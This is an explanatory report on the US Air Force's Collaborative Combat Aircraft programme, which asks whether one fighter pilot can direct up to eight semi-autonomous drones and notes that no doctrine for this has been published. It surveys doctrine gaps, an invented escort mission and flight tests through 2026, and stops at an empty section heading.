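# Operating Doctrine for One Fighter Pilot Directing Many Autonomous Aircraft, and Why It Has Not Been Written

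## The aircraft, the pilot's new job and the meaning of doctrine

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force intends to send into battle alongside crewed fighters. Software flies the jet, and a pilot in one of the fighters, called the controlling pilot, gives it tasks. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22 and F-35 fighters, says one pilot may direct up to eight CCAs at once. Doctrine is the set of approved principles that commanders and crews learn and apply. As of December 2026, no major air force has published a doctrine for fighting this way. Air forces keep most of their tactical manuals secret, so some of this guidance may exist in secret.

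### The aircraft

*Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) defines CCAs as semi-autonomous combat aircraft that can carry different mixes of sensors, weapons and other equipment for different missions. Heather Penney is a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power research body that takes sponsorship from defence companies (Defense One, 2024).

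The main difference between a CCA and older military drones is who flies them. Each MQ-9 Reaper in the air needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, who control it over a satellite link. Penney writes that a CCA flies, navigates and manages its sensors by itself. The person in charge assigns tasks but does not fly the aircraft.

The aircraft's software has two parts. Flight autonomy is the safety-critical part that keeps the aircraft in the air and under control. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a tactical task, such as searching an area or closing on an enemy fighter. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the airframes. In June 2026 it put six companies under contract for mission autonomy and funded three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month contests, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future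 of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Until then, nobody can write down exactly how the aircraft will respond to a pilot's order, because companies are still competing to supply the program that governs the response.

The word "autonomous" is also imprecise. The Air Force prefers "semi-autonomous", and Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, its director of force design, said in January 2025 that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*.

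The Air Force wants these aircraft because it is short of fighters. In September 2021 Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, warned that the existing fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible conflicts with China over the Taiwan Strait. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens with his speech. CCAs are a cheaper way than crewed fighters to add numbers against a growing Chinese force, and they give Chinese commanders more targets to sort out. Penney favours the purchase, but in 2022 she called it a big bet because the Air Force was retiring older aircraft on the promise of technology not yet proven in combat.

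Two types are now in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics (prototype YFQ-42A) and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril (prototype YFQ-44A). When the Air Force ordered both in June 2026, it spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). That month it received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

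Operational service should begin around the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, that F-22 pilots are in line to be the first airborne controllers, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The cockpit equipment is modest. The Air Force's 2026 budget request included 142 tablets with cabling, at about $86,000 a set, enough for almost every combat-ready F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

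### The pilot as quarterback

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, described the controlling pilot as "calling plays". The phrase comes from American football, where the quarterback announces a rehearsed move and the team carries it out. Officers now call the pilot a "quarterback" as well. Here, a play is a named, rehearsed group behaviour that the pilot can order with one command. The pilot needs some form of authority over the aircraft to give such orders. The nearest existing category is tactical control, which lets a person direct a unit's movements for an assigned task without holding wider command over it.

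In March 2023 Kendall offered a second comparison, suggesting that CCAs be thought of as remotely controlled versions of the sensor pods, jamming pods and weapons that fighters already carry under their wings (Breaking Defense, 2023). A pod stays fixed to the aircraft, so the pilot needs to know only what it does when switched on. Treating a CCA as a teammate demands more of the pilot, who has to know where it will go, what it will report and what it will do when the plan fails. Penney argues for treating CCAs as teammates. She judges that their success in combat will depend more on how well they work with people than on the sensors and weapons they carry, and she wanted experienced crews to help write the software from the start.

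She also cites a precedent for the burden on the pilot. When McDonnell Aircraft designed the F-4, as the first powerful fighter radars were appearing, its engineers feared that one person could not manoeuvre the jet, work the radar and fire a guided missile at the same time, so they added a second cockpit for someone to manage the sensors and weapons. Better displays and computers later let the Air Force return to a single pilot in the F-15. The F-22 and F-35 also have one seat, and the Air Force now proposes that their pilots manage several other aircraft as well.

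### Where the number eight comes from

Official figures began low, with Kendall at first imagining one to five uncrewed aircraft for each crewed one. In 2023 he assumed two for planning purposes, which gave a total of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft for 200 next-generation fighters and 300 F-35s. According to Janes, he told reporters that the figure was "somewhat arbitrary" and that the eventual ratio would depend partly on what the technology could support.

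The total of 1,000 CCAs remains, although the assumption that produced it no longer holds. This matters for training because 1,000 CCAs need 500 controlling fighters at two per fighter, but only 125 at eight. With 500, directing CCAs would become an ordinary part of a fighter pilot's work, while with 125 it could be left to a small group of specialists.

Higher numbers came first from outside the government. A Mitchell Institute paper of late 2022 suggested six or seven CCAs per fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At a conference in September 2024, Kendall said that he had started with a range of three to five and that "we're talking about bigger numbers than that now", according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, showed reporters a control station at the same conference.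 John Clark, who then ran the division, said it was meant to help a pilot who has to fly an aircraft "and still interact with four to eight CCAs", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*.

Jim Taiclet, the company's chief executive, then dropped the lower end of the range. On Lockheed Martin's *LMT Q3 2024 Earnings Call* in October 2024, he said the company had used a tablet at a trade show to demonstrate control of eight CCAs through the F-35's flight control and communication systems. On the *LMT Q4 2024 Earnings Call* on 28 January 2025, he said more broadly that an F-35 could already serve as the control point for "up to eight autonomous drones", and that the company had shown this to the Secretary of the Air Force a few months earlier.

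Neither statement came with a description of a flight. The eight aircraft were almost certainly simulated, since the demonstration took place on an exhibition floor, and the company's other public demonstrations involved far fewer. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance*, its list of achievements for 2024, includes controlling one drone in flight with hardware and software built for future F-35 tests. The entry on the tablet mentions "multiple drones" but doesn't say how many or describe a flight.

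The list also covers a series of flights with the University of Iowa. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI Controlled Aircraft* (2024) describes how a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 training jet assigned targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets, which used simulated weapons against two mock enemies. The battle manager sat in the back seat while the person in front flew the jet. A year later, an F-22 pilot flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada sent commands to a single airborne drone, according to Lockheed Martin (2025).

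The company has shown an interface through which one person can address eight aircraft, but it has not shown publicly that a fighter pilot can direct eight well while flying and fighting. Researchers who study robot control use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can direct effectively. Fan-out depends on neglect time (how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention) and interaction time (how long each turn of attention takes). A tablet can display more aircraft without changing either time.

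The context of the claims is also a reason for some caution. Lockheed Martin had lost the first round of the CCA competition and was preparing for the second. Taiclet made his January remark in reply to an analyst who asked whether Washington might cut its F-35 orders.

Kunkel, an official with no aircraft to sell, gave some support for larger numbers on the day of Taiclet's second statement. He said that the Air Force had expected small ratios and was finding that "it's bigger than we thought". He credited testing and simulation, and said that fairly simple software had reduced the pilot's workload enough to make larger groups practical. He gave no figures because the exact ratio was classified. In December 2026, Trevithick found that the number the Air Force expects one person to manage was still "not entirely clear". The ratios on record ranged from three to eight per fighter, and the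 figure of eight came from a manufacturer.

### An invented mission

This invented case assumes that the manufacturer's claim is true. One F-22 is protecting a radar plane, a large, unarmed aircraft whose radar lets commanders follow enemy aircraft at long range. Eight CCAs fly with the F-22. Four carry air-to-air missiles, two carry sensors to find and track the enemy, and two carry jammers to interfere with enemy radars. The F-22 pilot, alone in the cockpit, directs all eight.

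No air force has announced a formation of this kind, but the jobs are realistic. Defense One reported that in a Mitchell Institute wargame in July 2023, three teams used CCAs as sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon launchers against Chinese air defences. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Developing New Collaborative Combat Aircraft Technology for F-35s* (2024) describes similar uses, from a simple "missile truck" that carries extra weapons for the fighter to a more capable aircraft that flies well ahead and extends what the pilot can see.

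The F-22 and its CCAs are in contested airspace, where an enemy can shoot at them and jam or deceive their radios, radars and navigation. Enemy fighters approach the radar plane from two directions just as jamming begins to drown out the F-22's radios. One of the missile carriers goes into lost link, meaning it can no longer exchange data with its controller.

The pilot now has to decide whether to split the three remaining missile carriers between the two threats or keep them together near the radar plane. The pilot also needs to know whether the silent aircraft is still following its last order or has turned for home. If the enemy shoots down the F-22, somebody else has to take over the CCAs or they have to operate without a controller. Human wingmen would draw on years of shared training. With CCAs, people have to decide before take-off how to handle these situations, and put those decisions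 partly into the pilot's training and partly into software.

### Doctrine and its neighbours

Armed forces record such answers in several kinds of document, which differ in who approves them and how strictly crews must follow them. Doctrine is the set of officially approved principles for using forces. A service teaches it to all its members and expects them to apply it with judgment, so a commander may depart from it for good reason. A long-standing principle of American air doctrine, for example, is that one air commander should direct air power across a whole theatre of war while crews decide how to fly their own missions.

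A concept of operations is narrower and describes how a commander intends to use a particular capability. Under the F-22 force's "Rapid Raptor" concept, for instance, four fighters and a C-17 transport carrying ground crew and weapons would move to a distant airfield and be ready to fight within about a day.

Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, are the detailed methods crews use to carry out a task. The US Navy pilot John Thach worked out a famous one in 1941 against the more agile Japanese Zero. Two fighters flew side by side and kept turning towards each other, so that a Zero chasing one of them came into the sights of the other.

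Rules of engagement are orders that state when and against whom a crew may use force. During much of the Vietnam War, American crews had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing at it, even though their Sparrow missiles could reach targets too distant to see. Policy comes from higher up, from political leaders and department heads who decide what the forces may do, buy or become. In April 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered the services to let women fly combat aircraft, which did not change how the aircraft were flown.

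In the invented mission, each kind of guidance would have its own questions to answer.

| Kind of guidance | Question for the F-22 and its eight CCAs |
|---|---|
| Policy | May a CCA ever fire without a person's approval? |
| Doctrine | Who holds authority over the CCAs, and on what principle does it pass to someone else? |
| Concept of operations | How will a commander use such formations to protect radar planes over a campaign? |
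| TTPs | Where do the jammers fly, and which play answers an attack from two sides? |
| Rules of engagement | Which approaching aircraft may the pilot treat as hostile today? |

Much of this was still unwritten when the Air Force began to commit money. Penney reported in 2022 that the Air Force had not developed concepts for using CCAs in teams with crewed aircraft, and she urged it to write TTPs as well. In January 2025 TWZ described the service as still developing both.

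Outsiders can judge progress on doctrine more easily than on TTPs. Air forces often classify TTPs because an enemy who read them would know what a formation was about to do, so a finished set for CCAs might never become public. Doctrine has to reach a whole service and often its allies, and the US Air Force publishes most of its own, so any reader can check it for gaps.

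## What American doctrine says now and where it stops

### The published list

The LeMay Center writes the US Air Force's doctrine and summarises it in the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026). The 20 April edition lists 29 publications and two shorter doctrine notes, on subjects from nuclear operations to weather and public affairs. None is about CCAs or teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The book also charts the matching joint publications, which apply to all the services, and shows none on the subject.

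None of the Air Force's fifteen later doctrine revisions, finished or planned, is devoted to CCAs. In its newsletter *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the Air Force reported that it had released six revised publications on 1 May 2026, was working on four more and had planned another five.

If CCAs are added to an existing publication, it will most likely be in *Counterair Operations*, one of the four in progress. Counterair means gaining control of the air and protecting friendly forces from air and missile attack, so it would cover an F-22 and eight CCAs guarding a radar plane. The current version dates from June 2023, before either type of CCA had flown. Reviewers had until 6 March 2026 to comment on the new draft, according to *Doctrine TMT*, a U.S. Air Force web page that tracks drafts.

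The Air Force has one recent text on uncrewed aircraft, an advisory that the LeMay Center released in August 2025. As its title suggests, *Air Force Releases Timely Doctrine Advisory on Airspace Control for UAS-Dominated Battlefields* (2025) concerns traffic and threats in low airspace crowded with drones. It doesn't cover a fighter pilot directing uncrewed aircraft.

All of this is operational doctrine, which guides commanders and their staffs. The Air Force also calls TTPs "tactical doctrine" and keeps them in separate series. The Smart Book names one series for weapon systems but doesn't list its manuals. Work at the tactical level is under way. The Air Force created a unit in June 2025 to find out how to use CCAs in war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experimental Operations Unit*. In February 2026 Gen. Dale White said the Airmen working on the problem would get aircraft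 that summer, the magazine's *Gallery of USAF Weapons* reports.

### The note on artificial intelligence

The closest published text is Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 8 April 2025. It is "authoritative and informational, but not directive", so a squadron can learn about AI from it, but it contains no orders. According to the Smart Book, the note covers the "what" and the "why" of adopting AI but not the "how".

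The note's main idea is human-machine teaming. Software processes data quickly, people supply intuition and judgment, and the AI acts as the airman's "tireless digital wingman". The note mentions CCAs briefly, as an example of AI working alongside crewed aircraft. The Air Force article *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* calls the note a "doctrinal bridge" between current policy and emerging operational needs, and points to an appendix that helps Airmen decide whether and how to use an AI tool. The appendix is useful for choosing software for an office or an intelligence cell, but an F-22 pilot directing eight aircraft needs much more specific guidance.

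The note also lists the usual labels for human supervision. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. The Air Force declines to endorse these categories, and there is a good case for that, because no single label fits the formation in the invented mission. The pilot might approve every missile shot, supervise the two jammers lightly and have no contact with the silent missile carrier. A list of the decisions that the pilot keeps would work better, but the only published rules of that kind are in a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons and concern the use of force.

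The Air Force could add provisional guidance on CCAs before the aircraft mature, in the same form as its other doctrine note, from August 2022. That note covers Agile Combat Employment, a scheme for spreading aircraft across many small airfields. The service classed it as "emerging doctrine" so that it could revise the ideas quickly as it learned.

### Authority and intent

Any such guidance would have to fit the Air Force's operating principle of centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. This wording replaced "centralized control, decentralized execution" in 2021, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

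In the invented mission, centralized command means one air commander is responsible for the whole air effort and decides how much of it goes to protecting radar planes. Distributed control means this commander can authorize a subordinate, such as a wing commander, to plan and run part of the campaign. This matters most when an enemy may cut the links to headquarters. Decentralized execution means the F-22 pilot decides in the air how to meet enemy fighters coming from two directions.

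The Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) reserves the word "control" for a commander's authority and calls the activity of directing aircraft "battle management". By these definitions, a pilot directing other aircraft manages a battle and doesn't exercise control. A joint force commander generally delegates tactical control to the air component commander, who is well above the pilot in the chain of command.

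The mission commander is a better fit. This officer leads a large formation drawn from several units but has no command responsibility for them. Mission commanders act for the air component commander, who lets them choose the tasks needed to complete the mission. Under this model, an F-22 pilot could direct CCAs that belong to another squadron without becoming their commander.

The model works less well one level down, between the pilot and the CCAs. A mission commander leads people, and the Air Force's approach depends on what people can do with a short order. *Mission Command* (2023), which sets out that approach, asks commanders to state what they want and why, and to let subordinates work out how. It includes the case of Marshall Webb, a lieutenant colonel who had seven helicopters on the US east coast on 11 September 2001. He and his crews worked for a week from the order "go help Americans",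 flying rescue and medical missions to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking for further guidance.

Those three words were enough because the crews already knew what help meant, which risks were worth taking and whom to ask at the scene. The Air Force calls this shared understanding. It also expects "disciplined initiative", which means finding a new way to serve the commander's purpose when existing orders no longer fit. A CCA can store a purpose as a set of priorities, such as keeping enemy fighters a given distance from the radar plane. But it may not recognise when those priorities have stopped serving the purpose, and no published American doctrine explains how a pilot should judge whether it would.

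The Air Force's *Command and Control* says that recent operations have treated decentralized execution as a set of agreed permissions of the form "if this, then you can do that". It rejects this reading because modern war requires giving subordinates more latitude. Yet such permissions are the obvious way to govern a machine. People would decide before take-off what a CCA may do if it loses contact, or if an enemy comes within a certain range. The limits are likely to take this form even where the flying software has learned its behaviour from data.

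The existing texts allow for some of this. Commanders may grant "conditions-based authorities", which apply only in circumstances set out in a plan. They also tell subordinates what they must and must not do, and engineers can turn many of these limits into software. The Air Force wrote these provisions for people who could use their own judgment within the limits.

Its own history shows the danger of leaving that judgment out. During the Linebacker II raids on North Vietnam in 1972, planners in Nebraska repeatedly sent B-52s towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and brought them out by the same routes. They also fixed the bank angle for the turn after bomb release. *Mission Command* counts 24 bombers shot down or damaged. The crews knew that the orders were contributing to the losses, but headquarters ignored their reports. CCAs that repeated a stored play could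 become just as predictable, and they would have no crew aboard to notice the problem.

The doctrine also lets commanders keep decisions to themselves when subordinates "lack the ability, knowledge, information, or awareness needed to make decisions". An air force could decide that CCAs fit this description and leave every important choice to the pilot. That would cause problems once jamming started. The Air Force warns that keeping authority can raise tactical risk when information stops flowing, and it illustrates the delay this can cause with a case from Bosnia in March 1994. French troops near Bihac came under artillery fire, and two NATO attack aircraft reached them within minutes of the call for help. A United Nations envoy then took several hours to approve an attack. By then the crews were struggling with weather, communications and lost targets, and the mission ended without a strike.

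### Flight lead and wingman

Fighter pilots already have detailed rules for working together, and Penney's *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022) proposed them as the model for CCAs. A standard formation has four aircraft in two pairs. The flight lead directs all four and flies with a wingman, the number two. Number three leads the second pair, with number four as wingman, and normally takes over if the flight lead has to leave.

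Part of the arrangement is written down. The U.S. Air Force's F-16 operating manual, *AFMAN11-2F-16V3* (2026), for example, begins its normal procedures with preflight checks, visual signals and arming. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) cover the fighting. In the briefing before take-off, the lead settles the day's details, such as who searches which part of the sky and at what fuel level each pilot turns for home. Pilots call these agreements "contracts".

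The wingman's obligations to the lead are narrow. In *How to be a great wingman*, an Air Force article, a former F-16 wingman listed his tasks in order of priority: keep the lead in sight, hold his position, shoot down what the lead told him to shoot down, and put his bombs on target. He had authority to decide only how to carry out those tasks.

That could almost be a specification for a CCA, but the job can be so narrow only because a trained pilot is doing it. *Tactical Formation*, a navy training text, makes shared lookout the basis of mutual support, with the pilots coordinating how they scan the sky. Wingmen also watch the lead's aircraft for signs of a fault. On long flights over water, according to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, they are there to help if something goes wrong. Much of the rest is unwritten. A good wingman learns the lead's habits, knows when a radio call would be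 a distraction and speaks up when the lead is about to make a mistake. The lead is responsible for the flight's safety and avoids manoeuvres that the wingman can't follow.

Several of these duties carry over to a CCA fairly easily. It can hold a position, search an assigned part of the sky, report its fuel and faults, and attack a target that a person has chosen. Penney notes that in one early Lockheed Martin trial, an AI-controlled F-16 left its crewed lead to carry out a strike and then rejoined the formation. A CCA can also warn of an approaching missile or a likely collision, because engineers can define those events beforehand.

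The requirement to keep the lead in sight is harder to apply to a CCA. A human wingman whose radio fails can still see the lead, follow a turn and understand a hand signal. A CCA flying far ahead of the fighter has only its data link, which the enemy may be jamming.

The duties that depend on understanding the lead and the purpose of the mission don't carry over. Nobody should count on a CCA to notice that the pilot has misread the situation, to question a bad order or to take charge of the other aircraft on its own judgment. Nor can a CCA accept responsibility for what it does. In a flight of human pilots, number three runs half of the formation for the lead. The F-22 pilot has eight aircraft and no such deputy, unless somebody designs software for that job.

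The Air Force holds in *Mission Command* that trust can't be ordered and has to grow through shared experience. Penney points out that when a CCA is lost, its replacement arrives with exactly the same skills, because those skills depend on its program. Experience with one aircraft therefore applies to every other aircraft running the same software, which is an advantage over human wingmen. But a single update could change all eight aircraft overnight, and no published doctrine covers how much of the pilot's earlier experience would still count.

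### Remotely piloted aircraft

The Air Force has flown armed drones in combat since 2001, but its published list of doctrine contains no separate volume on remotely piloted aircraft. Drone crews follow the same general publications as everyone else, along with the kind of operating manuals that F-16 pilots use.

That is enough because every aircraft has its own crew. A commander who wants a Reaper to watch a road gives the job to its two-person crew, who can understand the purpose, ask questions and answer for the result. They sit far from the aircraft, but mission command applies to them just as it does to a crew in a cockpit.

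Eight Reapers in the air need 16 people at the controls, none of whom has another aircraft to fly, whereas a single fighter pilot directs the eight CCAs while also flying a fighter. Guidance for Reaper crews doesn't have to explain which aircraft to attend to first, or which can safely be left alone for several minutes.

When a Reaper loses its satellite link, its crew treat the loss as an emergency because the pilot can no longer control the aircraft. Penney argues that CCAs, by contrast, must be able to continue their missions when communications fail, which makes lost contact an ordinary part of combat to plan for.

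Reaper operations offer one useful precedent for transferring control in flight. A crew near the runway often launches the aircraft and then passes it to a second crew, who may be on another continent. Control of CCAs may also be transferred in flight, perhaps between a fighter pilot and an operator aboard a larger aircraft. But a Reaper passes from one full crew to another, and existing practice doesn't cover a fighter pilot who has to take on four more aircraft in the middle of a fight.

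### What the existing texts settle

The table applies the published American texts to the invented mission.

| Question | Status | What the texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the whole air effort? | Answered | One air component commander |
| Can a pilot direct aircraft from another unit without commanding it? | Answered | Mission commanders already do so |
| May a commander withhold decisions from a subordinate unable to make them? | Answered | Yes, at some cost in speed and flexibility |
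| What kind of authority does the controlling pilot hold over CCAs? | Partly answered | The mission commander's role is close, but no text applies it to CCAs |
| How should people and software divide the work? | Partly answered | AI should support human judgment; there is no list of who decides what |
| Can permissions set before take-off govern a CCA? | Partly answered | Plans may grant conditional authority, but the rules assume a human subordinate |
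| How many CCAs may one pilot direct? | Open | No figure and no method for setting one |
| What should a CCA do when its orders no longer fit? | Open | Human subordinates use initiative; there is no equivalent for a machine |
| What should the silent missile carrier do? | Open | Isolated people act on the commander's intent; there is no rule for a CCA |
| Who takes over if the enemy shoots down the F-22? | Open | Human formations have a deputy; this one does not |
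| How far can a pilot rely on a CCA after a software update? | Open | Trust comes from shared experience, with nothing on changed software |

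## What has been flown and simulated so far

American doctrine gives no figure for how many CCAs one pilot may direct, so the main public evidence comes from flights and simulators. The highest ratio on record in live flight is three drones to one fighter, which the US Navy reached in 2022. Navy pilots have directed "multiple" CCAs in a government simulator, but the Navy published no number. The figure of eight rests on Lockheed Martin's trade-show demonstration. Most flights since 2022 have used a single drone, although the drones have become more like the aircraft the Air Force will take to war.

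### Three drones and a Super Hornet

The Navy flew its tests at Point Mugu in California and announced them in July 2022. The Naval Air Systems Command's *US Navy Super Hornet teams with unmanned aerial vehicles in flight demos* describes four flights in which F/A-18 Super Hornet pilots entered commands on a tablet. A processor in the fighter sent the commands to three uncrewed aircraft, which performed manoeuvres used in combat missions. Boeing and BAE Systems took part, and two Navy test squadrons supported the tests.

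Everstine's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Demo Unmanned Teaming With Super Hornet* describes the scenarios as "combat representative". The Navy did not disclose the type of drone, according to FlightGlobal, so the ratio is hard to interpret. Three drones that repeat programmed turns need far less of a pilot's attention than three that search for enemy fighters. NAVAIR also did not specify whether the Super Hornet was the one-seat version or the two-seat version, in which a second crew member could have shared the work.

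NAVAIR reported only one result, that the drones carried out every command. This is good evidence that the tablet, the data link and the drones' software worked together. It doesn't show how well the pilots flew or fought while giving the commands, and any limit on the number of drones per pilot would have to be based on that.

### Two drones each at Eglin

The highest ratio the Air Force has publicly reported in live flight is two drones to one pilot. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two jet-powered XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat training scenario. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, Air Force Research Laboratory) describes the exercise. The article is undated, but it lists Gen. Ken Wilsbach as head of Air Combat Command, a post he held before he became the Air Force's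 chief of staff.

This was a service test, run by the laboratory, the Air Force Test Center, Air Combat Command and the Navy with money from a Pentagon fund for experiments. It is the closest public match to the invented mission because pilots of real fighters each directed more than one aircraft in a combat scenario. If all four drones flew at once, as the account implies, someone had to decide which drones belonged to which fighter and how to keep the two groups apart. The Air Force has not published how it did this.

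An F-16C has one seat, so its pilot had to fly the jet and direct the drones alone, while an F-15E carries a second crew member who manages sensors and weapons. Comparing the two crews would have given some idea of how much a second person helps. Hodges writes that the flight reduced pilot workload but gives no measurements. He also doesn't describe the cockpit interface or mention any jamming.

The battle manager in Lockheed Martin's 2024 flights with the University of Iowa also directed two aircraft but did not have to fly one at the same time, so the F-16C pilot directing two drones had the more demanding task.

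### Company flights with a stand-in aircraft

The next flights paired an F-22 with one drone, an MQ-20 Avenger. The MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet, has stood in for a CCA in tests for more than five years.

On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics paid for its part in the demonstration from its own research budget and announced the result at the Dubai Airshow, while competing with Anduril for the CCA production contract. Lockheed Martin then stated that its Skunk Works division had "led and orchestrated" the flight. L3Harris supplied the radio in each aircraft.

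A General Atomics spokesman described the mission as hypothetical. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* also quotes Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with a control tablet, as saying that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone work its weapons and think about a second aircraft. Atwood's company builds such control systems, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. TWZ adds that nobody outside the classified world knows how much similar testing has already taken place.

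The second flight, on 13 February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, was a joint effort with the Air Force. The pilot used a tablet running Bashi, a control program that Autonodyne is developing under an Air Force contract. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists orders to perform tactical manoeuvres, change the route, fly a combat air patrol and engage airborne threats. An aircraft on combat air patrol stays in an assigned area, ready to intercept attackers, which is roughly what the four missile carriers in the invented mission have to do. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the threat engagement tasks were simulated, although General Atomics wrote of a "live engagement".

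Eleven days later, an MQ-20 joined a large Air Force exercise and used an infrared sensor to locate a target without switching on a radar. This time the interface was General Atomics' own TacPad, and low-orbit satellites carried the commands (General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026)). The use of two interfaces within two weeks suggests that the cockpit equipment was still far from settled. Detailed procedures are difficult to write in that situation, because the steps for giving an order depend on the pilot's screen.

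On 27 May 2026 General Atomics announced that a pilot in an F-35 on the ground had sent commands to an MQ-20 in flight. The pilot sat in the cockpit with a tablet running Bashi, and the commands reached the drone by satellite (General Atomics, *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, 2026). The MQ-20 changed course and manoeuvred as directed. It sent back its position, altitude and speed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*). General Atomics did not disclose the date of the test (The Aviationist, *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing*, 2026).

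The test showed that an F-35 can reach a drone beyond the range of a direct radio link, and that the same control program can work in two types of fighter. It provides almost no evidence on workload, because a pilot in a parked aircraft does not have to fly it or avoid anyone.

### The first tests with real CCAs

In April 2026, the Air Force's squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit finished an exercise at Edwards with the YFQ-44A, in which its Airmen worked on procedures for deploying, launching and maintaining the aircraft (U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026)). The Air Force's account doesn't mention a fighter pilot directing a CCA, but it describes the unit's job as writing the first TTPs. The exercise gave the unit experience operating the aircraft well before they were finished.

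Flights alongside crewed fighters followed in the summer. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the unit's activities during Valiant Shield, an exercise in the Pacific, included a flight by an MQ-28 with an F-15EX and a trial of arming and refuelling at a forward site. Boeing first developed the MQ-28 for Australia, and it is not part of the Air Force's CCA programme.

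The two American types also flew in formation with crewed fighters, the YFQ-44A with an F-35A in July and the YFQ-42A with an F-35A and an F-15E by September. The fighter pilots did not control the drones on these flights. In late September, actual teaming trials were still "on the horizon" (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

In the first such trial, in early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Anduril had first tried the software in simulation, then with real hardware connected to the simulation, and finally on the aircraft. A YFQ-44A had also fired a missile at a digital target (U.S. Air Force's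 *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*).

This flight is the best public evidence that the basic arrangement works with the intended fighter and a drone built for the job. 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, that the Experimental Operations Unit and a test squadron from Nellis took part. The people who will write the first tactics therefore had direct access to what happened.

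The Air Force's language also shows that its doctrine is behind its flight tests. It described the event as "airborne tactical command and in-flight control" (Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), but its doctrine would class the pilot's work as battle management. The test team may have meant only that the pilot could direct the drone's actions, but a doctrine writer would have to decide whether the pilot also had formal authority over it.

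In November, CCAs flew together in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, using Hivemind, a mission autonomy program from Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). This result concerns coordination among the drones, so it doesn't raise the number that a pilot has directed. It could affect that number later, because a pilot who can give one order to a group of four has much less to do than one who must give four orders and keep the aircraft from getting in each other's way.

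At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida for Emerald Flag. The exercise is the first large one for the Air Force's own CCAs, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it their largest evaluation so far. Emerald Flag usually focuses on communications networks and command and control (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

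Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the CCAs would join older fighters and stealth fighters in an attack on an enemy's air power. The unit would try a complete chain of CCA tasks live for the first time. "It'll be small," he said. By early December, the Air Force had not published any results or said how many CCAs each pilot would direct. Even if one pilot directed all four, that would be half as many as in the invented mission.

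### Simulators

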